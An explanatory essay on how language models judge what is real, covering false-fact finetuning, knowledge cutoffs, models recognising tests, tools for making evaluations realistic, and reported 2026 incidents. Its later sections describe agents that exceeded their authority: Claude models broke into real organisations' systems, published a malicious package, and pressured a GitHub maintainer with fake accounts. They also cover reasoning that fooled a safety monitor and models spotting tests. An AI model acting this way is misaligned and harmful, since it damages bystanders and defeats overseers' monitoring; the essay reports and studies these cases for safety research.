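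Models finetuned in the usual way on a single false fact lost much of this ability, although their scores on three general benchmarks hardly changed. The models trained with tags kept most of it. The loss is perhaps the most worrying result for anyone who hopes that models have a robust sense of what is real, since a false fact about baking or golf should not affect how a model treats the Ondari River. A likely explanation is that the training documents surround the false fact with invented people, institutions and studies, all described as real, so the model learns to accept unfamiliar names in general.

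### Old names for birds

Training text can also change a model's answers about subjects it never mentions. In December 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model to give outdated names for birds made it answer as if it were in the nineteenth century. Old bird names are not false statements, and a list of them contains no claim about the present date.

Joshi and colleagues' idea of personas offers an explanation. Outdated bird names are evidence about the author, so a model that has to produce them can predict them better by imitating the sort of author who would have used them. Such an author would also have written about telegraphs and horse-drawn carriages, so the model comes to write as if it were in the author's century.

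This could be a change of role rather than belief, much as an actor in a period play gives the wrong year without being confused about it. Asking for the date cannot distinguish the two. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) defines a similar nineteenth-century behaviour as a training target, and its 81 test questions include less obvious ones, such as where a seriously ill person should go and how to tell whether a storm is coming. Nineteenth-century answers to these would show that the change is broad, but a model playing a role could give them too. The challenges that Slocum and colleagues used would be more revealing, because a model that is only playing a role should be able to drop it when told to answer truthfully.

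Text about the model itself is a special case, because a false claim about a model may become true once the model has learned from it. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed whether Anthropic's model Claude games its tests but didn't show it doing so. In these preliminary experiments, the training could make the models game their tests either more or less often.

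### Learning which sources to trust

A reader who can't check a claim can still consider who made it. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model can learn to do this from prediction alone. They replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases, so that Cleopatra might become "xyz", and trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on two kinds of text. The first was questions and answers that gave facts about each alias, for example that xyz was a queen. The second was definitions that matched an alias to a famous person, each beginning with one of two random strings of letters.

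Each definition began with one of two strings, and nobody told the model what either string meant. Definitions that began with the first string always agreed with the questions and answers, while those that began with the second never did. In the next stage, the model saw only new definitions, about new aliases. When it later answered questions about the people those aliases referred to, it made more use of the definitions that began with the first string. The difference was small but statistically significant. It first became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and grew with model size.

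The researchers also tried a third string, which the model had never seen. When asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model did better with definitions marked by this string than with those marked by the reliable one. The researchers could not explain this result, but it suggests that the model had learned to discount a bad source more clearly than to favour a good one.

Slocum and colleagues rewrote their false documents to cite well-known people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none at all, and the strength of the planted belief stayed about the same. Replacing technical terms with everyday language weakened the belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic.

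The two findings are compatible. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' strings predicted perfectly whether a definition would agree with the other text, whereas a famous name is a much weaker clue. Slocum and colleagues' documents also all agreed with each other, so the model never had to choose between sources. Measuring trust in a source separately from the plausibility of its claims requires sources that disagree about equally plausible facts. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) does this with newspapers, government bodies and social media.

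### Text labelled false or fictional

The clearest sign that a text is unreliable would be a label saying that it is false or made up. Training a model on "It is false that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" makes "Rome" more probable after "the Eiffel Tower is in", even though one might expect the model to learn that the tower is somewhere else. This effect may not be confined to sentences that begin with "It is false that".

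Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a mild version of this leak. In the first stage of training, the definitions from the unreliable source made the model's answers slightly worse than having no definitions. The model had absorbed some of their content even though ignoring it would have helped it predict the questions and answers. The researchers think this happened simply because the alias and the wrong name appeared next to each other.

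*Represented but misread* (2026) provides related evidence from how models read negation. It trained probes on simple statements about cities and countries in two base models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, then applied them to negated statements. The probes separated true from false in reverse, scoring −1.28 and −1.43 on a scale where 0 means no separation and 4.54 is the maximum. The direction in the models' activity tracked whether the city and the country belonged together, regardless of the "not". Post-training corrected the models' answers where the base model had misread the negation. A base model that overlooks "not" when reading might plausibly overlook it when learning too, although these results are not evidence about learning from labelled text.

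Anthropic found that an early version of one of its commercial models sometimes referred to Jones Foods as a company involved in its training. Jones Foods is a chicken producer that existed only in fictional scenarios from one of Anthropic's experiments. The model had evidently learned the details of the scenarios without reliably learning that they were fictional.

Labels can work if the training also teaches a model what to do without them. When Sutradhar and Roger trained only on tagged documents, false beliefs also appeared without the tag, at a rate of 0.56. They then added ordinary conversations in which the tag was missing, empty or irrelevant and the model answered as it had before. With these examples and a low learning rate, belief without the tag stayed at the level of the untrained model. A novel's cover is a much weaker label, because people often write about Sherlock Holmes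 without saying he is fictional.

### Reality or the rest of the library

A false claim planted in the training text is harder to train into a model when it conflicts with other things the model has learned. This could reflect a check against reality, or only a check against the rest of the training text.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, removed the advantage that true statements usually have in numbers. He trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured the correct solution's share of the probability, compared with every wrong solution that his program could have produced:

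$$\text{share}=\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct})+\sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, scored 59.0%, and the smaller ones scored below 50%. When a single false rule produced all the errors for a given type of problem, no model favoured the correct solution. Scores ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%, and most of the shortfall from 50% arose because the false solutions were slightly shorter.

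This preprint has one author and covers small models and simple mathematics. One false rule of a different design did lose to the truth, with a share of 44.4%. Still, the main contrast supports the argument about shared errors, because truth had an advantage over mistakes without a pattern but generally not over systematic ones.

A model that learns which sources to trust can also be misled by false training text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model learned to trust sources whose definitions agreed with the questions and answers in its training text. If those answers had been false, the model would have learned to trust whichever source agreed with them.

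The resistance is therefore a check against the rest of the training text. The inverse square law appears in accounts of tides, satellites and planets because all of these obey it, so anyone faking a different law would have to rewrite all those accounts consistently. Dustin Johnson's decision appears in only a few news reports. Checking a claim against the rest of the text is a fairly good indirect check against the world when many people have independently observed the same thing, but a poor one for a single recent event.

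A direct check would need evidence that no author supplied. In the programming language Python, for example, `round(2.5)` gives 2, though many people would expect 3. Researchers could train a model to believe that it gives 3, then let the model run the command. If the model accepted the 2, it would be correcting its training text using an observed result. If it blamed a faulty installation instead, it would be doing what the Llama model did with the office in Albuquerque. Even if the model accepted the result, its parameters would normally stay unchanged, so it would probably still answer 3 in the next conversation.

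## How models judge dates, news and tests

A model's knowledge cutoff is the last date its training data covers. People use the model for months or years after that date, so they ask it about events that the data doesn't describe. If such an event is surprising enough, a true report of it can look like an error or fiction.

### The year a model takes for the present

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) uses verb tense to estimate the year a model treats as the present. It prompts the model with "In 1994 there", repeats this for every other year from 1950 to 2050, and records the tense of the next word. English uses "was" for a past year and "will be" for a future one, so the estimate is the year at which the tense changes. Across 13 models, this estimate was on average 0.85 years away from the end of the training data, compared with 2.71 years for an earlier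 method based on how well a model predicts dated text.

A model's estimate of the current year also depends on its training text. OLMo 2 went through two stages of pretraining on different data, and the year its grammar implied changed with the data. By the first of the two questions about the bridge, this sense of the present is borrowed from the training text, much as the model trained on outdated bird names took its nineteenth-century outlook from those names.

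Models differ in how readily they admit ignorance of recent events. *LLMLagBench* (2025) asks models about unpredictable events with known dates and looks for the points at which their scores drop. After the drop, Gemma 3-4B declined to answer 13% of the questions and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99%. *LLMLagBench* attributes this difference to post-training. A variant of Mistral Small 3.2 scored zero on 81.4% of 252 questions about later events, whereas the original model refused nearly all questions about 2025. It therefore seems that training can teach a model to admit ignorance of recent events, and that further training can undo this.

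Models also find recent claims harder to fact-check. In *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 70% on claims from before 2024 to 49% on the most recent ones. GPT-4o is an old model by now, but newer models also have a training cutoff.

### Genuine evidence that looked fake

*Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, a TechCrunch article reposted by BusinessGhana, describes what happened when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got access to Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025, a day before its release. The model's pretraining data ended in 2024, and it kept replying that the year was still 2024. When Karpathy showed it news articles, images and search results, it replied that he had uploaded AI-generated fakes and listed "dead giveaways" in the images. Karpathy then noticed that he had forgotten to turn on the search tool. After he turned it on, the model confirmed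 the headlines, accepted the date and apologised.

This closely resembles the case of the model that dismisses the photograph of the bridge. Some distrust was reasonable, because a user can forge a screenshot much more easily than search tool results. But the pictures were genuine, so the supposed signs of forgery were not good grounds for doubting them.

The bigger mistake was probably in the starting assumption. Bayes' rule, written with odds, separates that assumption from the evidence $E$:

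$$\frac{P(2025\mid E)}{P(2024\mid E)}=\frac{P(2025)}{P(2024)}\times\frac{P(E\mid 2025)}{P(E\mid 2024)}$$

Suppose the articles are 20 times as likely to turn up if the year is 2025 as if it is 2024 and somebody has faked them. A model that starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against 2025 then gives it a probability of about 2%, so forgery is still the better explanation. A model that starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour gives it more than 99%. The second starting point is much more sensible, because developers release models months after the training cutoff and nearly every conversation with a user therefore takes place after it. A model could work this out from its training text without knowing any recent news.

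Karpathy described a single session, so his account is no guide to how often this happens.

### What search changes

On 3 January 2026 the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Within hours, Wired asked several chatbots about it. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen," and that Perplexity suggested such claims came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Claude and Google's chatbot did not get the news wrong, according to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*.

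Wired attributed the errors to the knowledge cutoff, which for that version of ChatGPT was September 2024. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, which wrote the piece for CJR, disagrees. When it asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center blames the system that decides when to search. Searching takes time and computing power, and chatbots don't do it for every question. Perplexity told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and had given it fewer resources.

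This problem is hard to fix because a chatbot searches when something suggests that its stored knowledge may not be enough. If a model's training text consistently has Maduro in office, little in that text will trigger a search. The model is therefore most likely to reject news without checking it when the news contradicts its training text, which is when a check is most needed.

Even with search, a model may doubt real dates and news. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026), a forum post, gives examples from February 2026 in which Gemini 3 Pro could search the web. When the author asked who leads the US Department of War, the model gave the right name, but its chain of thought had described the news pages as "alternate reality or satire". In another example, the model's instructions gave the date as 12 February 2026, and its chain of thought treated this as further evidence of a test. (Later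 in 2026, an agent took the year as proof that its whole environment was staged.) Gemini's final answers were nearly always reasonable, so a reader who saw only those would not have noticed anything odd. One commenter wondered whether the suspicion came from training against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, because that training teaches a model to distrust strange claims about its situation. This is plausible, but nobody in the discussion had tested it.

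Even a model that has the right date may not use it. For Futurism's *Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027* (2026), a reporter asked several systems in January 2026 whether 2027 was next year. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered no, correctly gave the date as 15 January 2026, and then corrected itself. ChatGPT made and corrected the same mistake, while Gemini 3 answered correctly the first time. A likely cause is that 2027 was not next year when almost all of the training text was written, so "no" was the familiar answer.

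### Mentioning a test and recognising one

Developers and outside testers put models into invented situations to find out how they would act in real ones. The results are hard to interpret if a model can tell that the situation is invented. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) reports an early measurement of this ability. One of its methods is to put the record of an interaction in a model's context and ask whether it came from a test.

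Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, separate two things people often call evaluation awareness. A model shows unprompted awareness if it brings up the possibility of a test itself, in its output or chain of thought. Prompted awareness is how well it can tell tests from real use when asked. Measuring only unprompted awareness will usually give an underestimate, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Prompted awareness is closer to an upper limit, because the question may draw the model's attention to details it would otherwise have ignored.

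Souly and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute had models act as research assistants at an AI company and gave them opportunities to sabotage safety research. They used Petri, an open-source tool in which another model, the auditor, plays the user and makes up the result of every command the tested model runs. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without a chain of thought and 17.1% with one. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers could not see its chain of thought.

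These percentages count any mention, even a passing one, and the models often went on to treat the situation as real. Petri's auditor can go back and try a different approach if the tested model becomes suspicious, so the percentages also depend on how attempts are counted. Those above are averages over attempts. If a model mentions a test on only the first of three attempts, its average is 33%, but the rate would be 100% if one suspicious attempt were enough and 0% if only the last attempt counted.

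To measure prompted awareness, the researchers used records of their own colleagues' work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent:

1. A model summarised the task in each real session.
2. Petri ran the same task again with a simulated user and simulated computer output, in a set-up that copied Claude Code's instructions and tools.
3. A model read one real and one simulated record and chose the one more likely to come from a test.

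Most models did worse than chance at telling real sessions from simulated ones. The best, the pre-release Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. It could have gained a little by recognising its own style rather than by judging realism, because Sonnet 4.5 had produced all the real sessions, while the model doing the judging had produced the simulated ones.

The models identified simulated records much more easily when the records showed sabotage scenarios instead of ordinary coding tasks. Their explanations often cited the high stakes. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish awareness prompted by the environment, such as by unconvincing computer output, from awareness prompted by the task. A model can have the second kind just from knowing that people seldom ask an AI to do such things, without any evidence of fakery, so a real request of the same kind would make it just as suspicious.

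### Models as judges of realism

Testers have begun to use models' ability to judge realism to improve their tests. The second version of Petri has a realism filter, in which a model scores each of the auditor's actions against written instructions about what is realistic. If the score is too low, the auditor has to revise the action before the tested model sees it.

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) use the tested model's judgement to define what is realistic. A second copy of the tested model criticises a proposed action, the auditor revises it, and the copy chooses the version that looks more like real use. The main version of the method runs four such chains for every action, with two revisions in each. A knockout contest between the four results then decides which one the tested model sees.

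They measured the outcome with the realism win rate, which Kissane and colleagues had used before them. The judge, again a copy of the tested model, reads the complete record of a simulated test and the record of a real conversation, and ranks them by realism:

$$\text{win rate}=\frac{\text{pairs in which the simulated record ranks as more realistic}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A judge that could not tell them apart would give a win rate of 50%. A win rate of 2% means the judge found the simulation less realistic in 98 of 100 pairs.

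| Tested model and judge | Standard Petri | With criticism and revision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

GPT-5.5's results show why the two kinds of awareness need separate measurements. The model rarely mentioned a test unprompted, but it ranked the standard simulations as less realistic 99% of the time. Its chains of thought were often unavailable, so some of its suspicion may have been missed.

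In a separate comparison with a different auditor, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 gave standard Petri simulations a win rate of 66%, so it usually judged them more realistic than real conversations. Real people send chatbots half-finished questions and change the subject without warning, so a competent imitation can look more normal than a real conversation.

The researchers' other technique, DISH, runs the tested model inside the actual software that developers use, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI. The instructions, list of tools and automatic reminders are therefore the same as in real use, but the auditor still invents the user's messages and the results of the commands. In coding scenarios, DISH raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. The gains for three other models were too small to be statistically significant with so few scenarios.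 Combining DISH with criticism and revision gave the highest win rate for every model, but GPT-5.5 still reached only 9%.

No one knows whether people would agree with these rankings. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared a model's labels with human ones on 65 records, but only to check whether the model could spot a stated suspicion of a test. They did not compare the win rates with people's judgments. Experienced programmers could sort the same pairs, and where they disagreed with the models, checking the records would settle who was right.

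### Plots that give a test away

Souly and colleagues found that the ordinary version of Petri was often recognisable as a test because its tools were suspiciously convenient, its computer output was obviously fake and its users did not act like users. Their improved set-up removed much of this, and when comparing the two, Sonnet 4.5 judged the original more test-like 74% of the time.

Ahlqvist and colleagues' method made the test scenarios longer, more gradual and less overt. A standard scenario might contain documents that prove wrongdoing, a blunt order to leave the matter alone, and nobody to turn to for help. The revised scenarios lacked this combination. The more realistic tests also tended to stray from what they were supposed to test, especially with GPT-5.5. This is not surprising, since people rarely uncover crimes during a normal day at work.

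*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) found something similar with robots. In its eleven laboratory and household tasks, an instruction that seems harmless would cause harm because of something in the scene, such as a flammable curtain just above a candle. Six models faced each task in six forms, from a chat question about an imagined robot to control of a simulated robot arm with camera images. In some forms the model gives a single answer, while in others, called closed-loop, it acts, sees the result and acts again.

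When episodes had a hazard and visible reasoning, models suspected a test in 19% of single-answer episodes and 6% of closed-loop ones. Most of these cases came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The summaries of Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning contained no such suspicion, and the GPT models rarely returned any reasoning, so the percentages don't describe the six models equally well.

The camera images were plainly computer graphics, but the models rarely remarked that their surroundings were simulated. They were more sensitive to when the hazard appeared. In early versions of the benchmark it appeared at once, and models often suspected a test, so Alt put one or two uneventful tasks from the same shift before each hazard. A curtain above a candle is just as real at the start of a shift as an hour later, but a test is more likely than an ordinary shift to begin with such a hazard.

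The models' silence about the graphics is weak evidence that they failed to notice them. Developers commonly test robots in simulators, so a model might recognise the rendering and see no reason to comment. One task tests whether a model can tell an object from its image. The operator asks for a mug that is only a picture on a monitor, and trying to grasp it damages the screen. When a text log described the mug as "on the screen", most models took it for a mug standing on the monitor, and 50 of 60 episodes ended with the harmful action. With camera images the number fell to 30, and the three commercial models used evidence from the scene to recognise that the mug was a picture.

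### Detecting a simulation or recognising a genre

A model could score well on most of these measures just by having learned what tests look like, without detecting that anything is unreal. To separate the two abilities, an experimenter has to vary how much a situation looks like a test independently of whether it is simulated.

| | Looks like ordinary use | Looks like a test |
|---|---|---|
| Real | A programmer fixes a bug | A president's capture is in the news |
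| Simulated | An auditor model re-creates the bug fix | An assistant finds proof of a crime |

A model that recognises a genre sorts these cases by column, while one that detects simulation sorts them by row. Many win-rate tests in effect compare the bug fix with the crime. Both kinds of model get that comparison right, so it cannot show which kind is being tested.

In its chains of thought, Gemini 3 Pro labeled real news as simulated, and the models Souly and colleagues tested could hardly tell re-created coding sessions from real ones. Both results suggest that these models judge whether something is real by how realistic it looks.

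Ahlqvist and colleagues took the opening message from 50 real Claude Code sessions, had Petri simulate the rest, and compared each simulation with its original. With either of their techniques alone, two newer models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, picked out the simulation more than 80% of the time. The task was the same in both versions, so the models must have relied on something other than the task.

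The judge may have picked out the simulation because of a real flaw, such as a file that changes size between two commands for no reason. It may also have relied on style, because the auditor, Sonnet 4.6, wrote both the user's messages and the computer's output. An experimenter could test this by running the commands on a real computer and having the auditor write only the user's messages. If the judge still picked out the simulation as easily, it would be recognising the auditor's writing style.

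If a simulation produces the same record the real system would have, no judge can tell them apart from the finished record alone. A model that can still act could test the system by running a program to solve a problem whose answer is hard to find but easy to check, such as a large sudoku. An auditor making up the computer's output would have to solve the puzzle itself, and a wrong answer would expose it. A practice copy of a customer database on a real computer would still pass this check.

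## Agents that called real systems simulated in 2026

In 2026, several AI agents broke into real organisations' computers during security tests while describing those computers in their chains of thought as part of a simulation or exercise.

On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during capture-the-flag exercises. In these exercises, a model gets a fictional scenario and has to find a piece of secret information, the "flag", on another machine. According to their prompts, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had left the machines connected.

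Anthropic published a longer assessment, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), on 9 September and corrected two details the next day. The assessment added a fourth incident, from January. By then Anthropic had searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other case as serious. The models ran without the safeguards against hacking that come with Anthropic's released products, which is usual in tests of this kind.

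### How four models read the signs

| Model | What it said about the systems it entered | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | They belonged to the exercise | Tried to give up the task, could not because the command failed, and went on to attack |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The company was real but part of the exercise | Continued until it lost access |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The whole internet was simulated | Continued until the session ran out of time |
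| Internal research model | The internet was a sealed replica, though one company later turned out to be real | Stopped after recognising the company |

Opus 4.7 could usually tell that it was attacking a real company. Its intended target was fictional but had nearly the same name as a real company, and when the model found the real company's website, it described the people in the database as real users in its reasoning. Anthropic later reran the model from points during the attack and asked whether the company was real. The model answered yes 89% of the time. It also said 75% of the time that it was authorised to be there, but when Anthropic asked who had given permission, it always answered that nobody had.

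Opus 4.7 was wrong about whether it had permission to use the company's system, rather than about whether the company was real. It continued to interact with the system in about two-thirds of reruns, whether or not the researchers added further evidence that the company existed, in the form of a record showing that the business was years old. When a notice on the system forbade access, the rate fell to about 23%, and in most of those cases the model only read from the system.

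The internal research model did more checking. After its assigned target shut down, it spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real. One security certificate exactly matched the genuine one, but a reply came back faster than the model thought a real connection would allow. It decided that somebody had copied the entire internet, and it attacked machines it believed were other competitors' targets. Much later it recognised a real company's name and stopped.

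In July Anthropic took it as a hopeful sign that the newest of the three models was the one that stopped. The September assessment makes the stop look more like luck. When the researchers reran the model from just before that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It never stopped within ten actions when they replaced the company's name with an invented one. Recognising the company therefore did matter, but it was rarely enough to make the model end the attack.

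### Unfamiliar certificates and the year 2026

Mythos 5 caused the incident that worries Anthropic most. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. To open the account it needed, the model had spent hours looking for email addresses, phone numbers and money, which an exercise would be unlikely to involve.

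Mythos 5's reasoning had begun with the correct objection that publishing the package would be a real attack, and "NOT okay", if this were the real internet. It then gave two reasons for thinking that the internet was simulated. The first was that the model did not recognise the certificate authorities, which sign the certificates that verify websites' identities, although these authorities were genuine. The second was that the systems' clocks showed 2026, which the model took as proof of staging even though the year was 2026.

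Neither the date nor the unfamiliar certificate authority was strong evidence of a simulation. A real computer in 2026 shows the year 2026, and a simulated one usually would too, so the date hardly favours either explanation. It looks suspicious only if one assumes, as Gemini 3 did, that the present is still the period covered by its training data. The research model also considered whether the system was a "future-dated" replica. The certificate authority is slightly better evidence, but a model that knows its knowledge is out of date should expect to see unfamiliar names.

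### From false belief to biased reasoning

In its July account, Anthropic attributed the attacks to the models' false belief that what they found was part of the exercise. They believed this because they had been told there was no internet. Anthropic called the belief arguably reasonable, since designers of such exercises often include realistic details. It judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to act as its developers intend).

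The main evidence that the models held this belief was that they said so. In September, Anthropic withdrew its strong claims and wrote that it should not have based them solely on what Claude said it believed. It now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It does not claim that Mythos 5 was lying, and it found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

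The change rests largely on an experiment in which researchers took each output that Mythos 5 had received during the incident and showed it to a separate copy of the model without the preceding context. They asked each copy whether the output was evidence of a real or a simulated system. The copies labelled 79% of the outputs as likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, or about 1% of actions. It had described the outputs as part of the simulation 72% of the time and had not addressed the question 27% of the time.

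So fresh copies of Mythos 5 could recognise most of the evidence. The size of the gap between the copies and the original is harder to interpret, because only the copies had been asked about reality. The original had also read the prompt that said there was no internet, which gave it a reason to interpret the same evidence differently.

As with Gemini 3's news articles, Bayes' rule lets each new piece of evidence against such an instruction multiply the odds only if the pieces are independent of each other. If the instruction made a simulation 1,000 times as likely as the real internet, and each output were twice as likely from a real system as from a simulation, ten independent outputs would make the two about equally likely, because $2^{10}=1{,}024$. The outputs Mythos 5 saw weren't independent, because someone who had built a good copy of the internet would have got most of the pages right.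 The hundredth convincing page therefore adds little to the first, and some reluctance to abandon the instruction was reasonable. Mythos 5 needed a test that a copy would probably fail, but Anthropic found that it never carried out any systematic test after reaching the internet.

Mythos 5's chain of thought also misled an Anthropic monitor, a language model that checks records for sabotage and extreme recklessness. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions in this incident when the chain of thought was included, because the reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated, and about 50% when the chain of thought was removed.

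### What changed its words and what changed its actions

The researchers also paused the record of the incident at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Around action 70 of some 1,880, shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that they might. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400, although by then it had seen far more of the real internet.

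The figure rose again to about 40% after action 1,690, when the system replaced the long record with a summary to make room for further work, a step called compaction. The figure had fallen after an earlier compaction, so a summary does not reliably restore doubt. Still, such jumps would be expected if the answers depended heavily on how the text in front of the model described the situation.

Acknowledgement of possible harm also depended on the supposed audience, rising from 13% to 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators would not read. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled down its actions 7% of the time. In one exchange, it gave a 5% chance that its target was real. When asked why it was proceeding, it called the figure a "lazy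 hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less.

To see what would change the model's behavior, the researchers edited the record and let the model continue. Just before it committed to the package, they added signs of a real system, such as genuine-looking certificate details. The model then said that its target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. In one chain of thought, the model considered whether it was using the real index or a very complete simulation and concluded, "proceeding regardless".

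An unambiguous statement worked much better. The researchers added one line to the computer's output saying that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. The model then never published the package by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

Anyone building a simulation could have printed that line, whereas a genuine certificate is much harder to fake. Yet certificate details had changed only what the model said. In this experiment, a plain statement about the world influenced Mythos 5 more than evidence from which it had to draw its own conclusion. If this result generalises, it complicates the question of whether a model can correct text by looking at the world, because the correction also arrived as text.

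A user message limiting the task to the systems named in it stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. Without such a reminder, the model never stopped. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity gives it a kind of momentum.

### Looking for doubt inside the model

Anthropic used two tools to look for signs in Mythos 5's internal activity that the model represented its surroundings as real without stating this in its output. A natural language autoencoder turns a model's activity at one point into a descriptive paragraph. The template lens measures how closely the activity resembles the average activity before a particular word.

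The template lens showed raised signals for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched sentences. The autoencoder's descriptions indicated that something was real in 44 of the 234 actions whose reasoning explicitly mentioned a simulation. They also described some of the model's answers as rationalisation, for instance as "building a justification for continuing", but did so consistently for only 103 of 2,430 answers.

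This is weak evidence, as Anthropic says. The autoencoder's descriptions can include made-up details. A description of a "real" checkout page may only mean that the page loaded and had the usual buttons. When a model argues that its surroundings are simulated, it is building a justification, and an accurate description of the text would mention that whether or not the model believed the argument.

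The other methods also have limits. Small changes in the wording of a question changed Mythos 5's answers. Edited records do not perfectly reproduce the original situation, and a model that resumes from a record full of harmful actions may continue them partly because they are already in the record. Other models did most of the grading, and the researchers could not check every grade. Anthropic therefore has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage.

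It also reran the exercise from the beginning in simulations, where Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning treated something about the situation as fake, which was correct this time. The simulations therefore cannot show how often the same models would attack real systems.

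Anthropic had engaged METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, for an initial eight weeks, with access to records and employees, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. METR had published no findings on these incidents by late October, so both accounts of them come from Anthropic.

### The maintainer on GitHub

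The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately given the models in its security tests internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. According to AISI (2026), the attempt caused no real-world harm.

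AISI published its investigation on 23 October, and a preprint followed in November. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, concentrated on the maintainer, whom Mythos 5 had called a "persona". They proceeded as follows:

1. They took the compaction summary from just before the model submitted its code, and replaced misleading words, such as "personas" with "people".
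2. They added up to 16 clarifications. One noted that the account was older than the exercise, another that the maintainers were outside the authorised targets, and another that the attack would affect real people.
3. They either let a model continue from the summary, with another model inventing the computer's responses, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section headed with an instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

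The edited summary still listed the attack as a next step, which may have led the model to continue. This could also explain why plain statements failed here but a single line worked in Anthropic's experiment, where it appeared in the latest output rather than in a long document. But the model still had a reason to stop and ask, because the summary contradicted itself about whether to attack a stranger.

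Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol showed the same gap between answers and actions. They all frequently continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. Opus 5.5 did not attack, though Järviniemi and colleagues think it may have been quicker to suspect that its behaviour was being tested. The gap depended somewhat on the question, and was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real.

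Mythos 5 also stood out in Anthropic's own analysis of the incident. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that it began the attack in 83% of reruns from one point in the record, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

### Reasons for thinking a person is simulated

Mythos 5 said that the maintainer was not a real person. Its most common invalid reason, which appeared in 90% of its classified answers, was that the project contained a file called CLAUDE.md. Programmers use such files to give Claude instructions for helping them write code. Mythos 5 inferred that an AI agent ran the project or that somebody had planted the file as bait, but a human programmer who uses Claude could equally well have added it.

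In 12% of answers, the model again cited the year 2026. It occasionally argued that independent sources agreed too well about dates, although sources in a real world should agree. Some of its arguments were circular. For example, it reasoned that the maintainer must be part of the exercise because an exercise would never require an attack on a real bystander. This assumes that the exercise required the attack.

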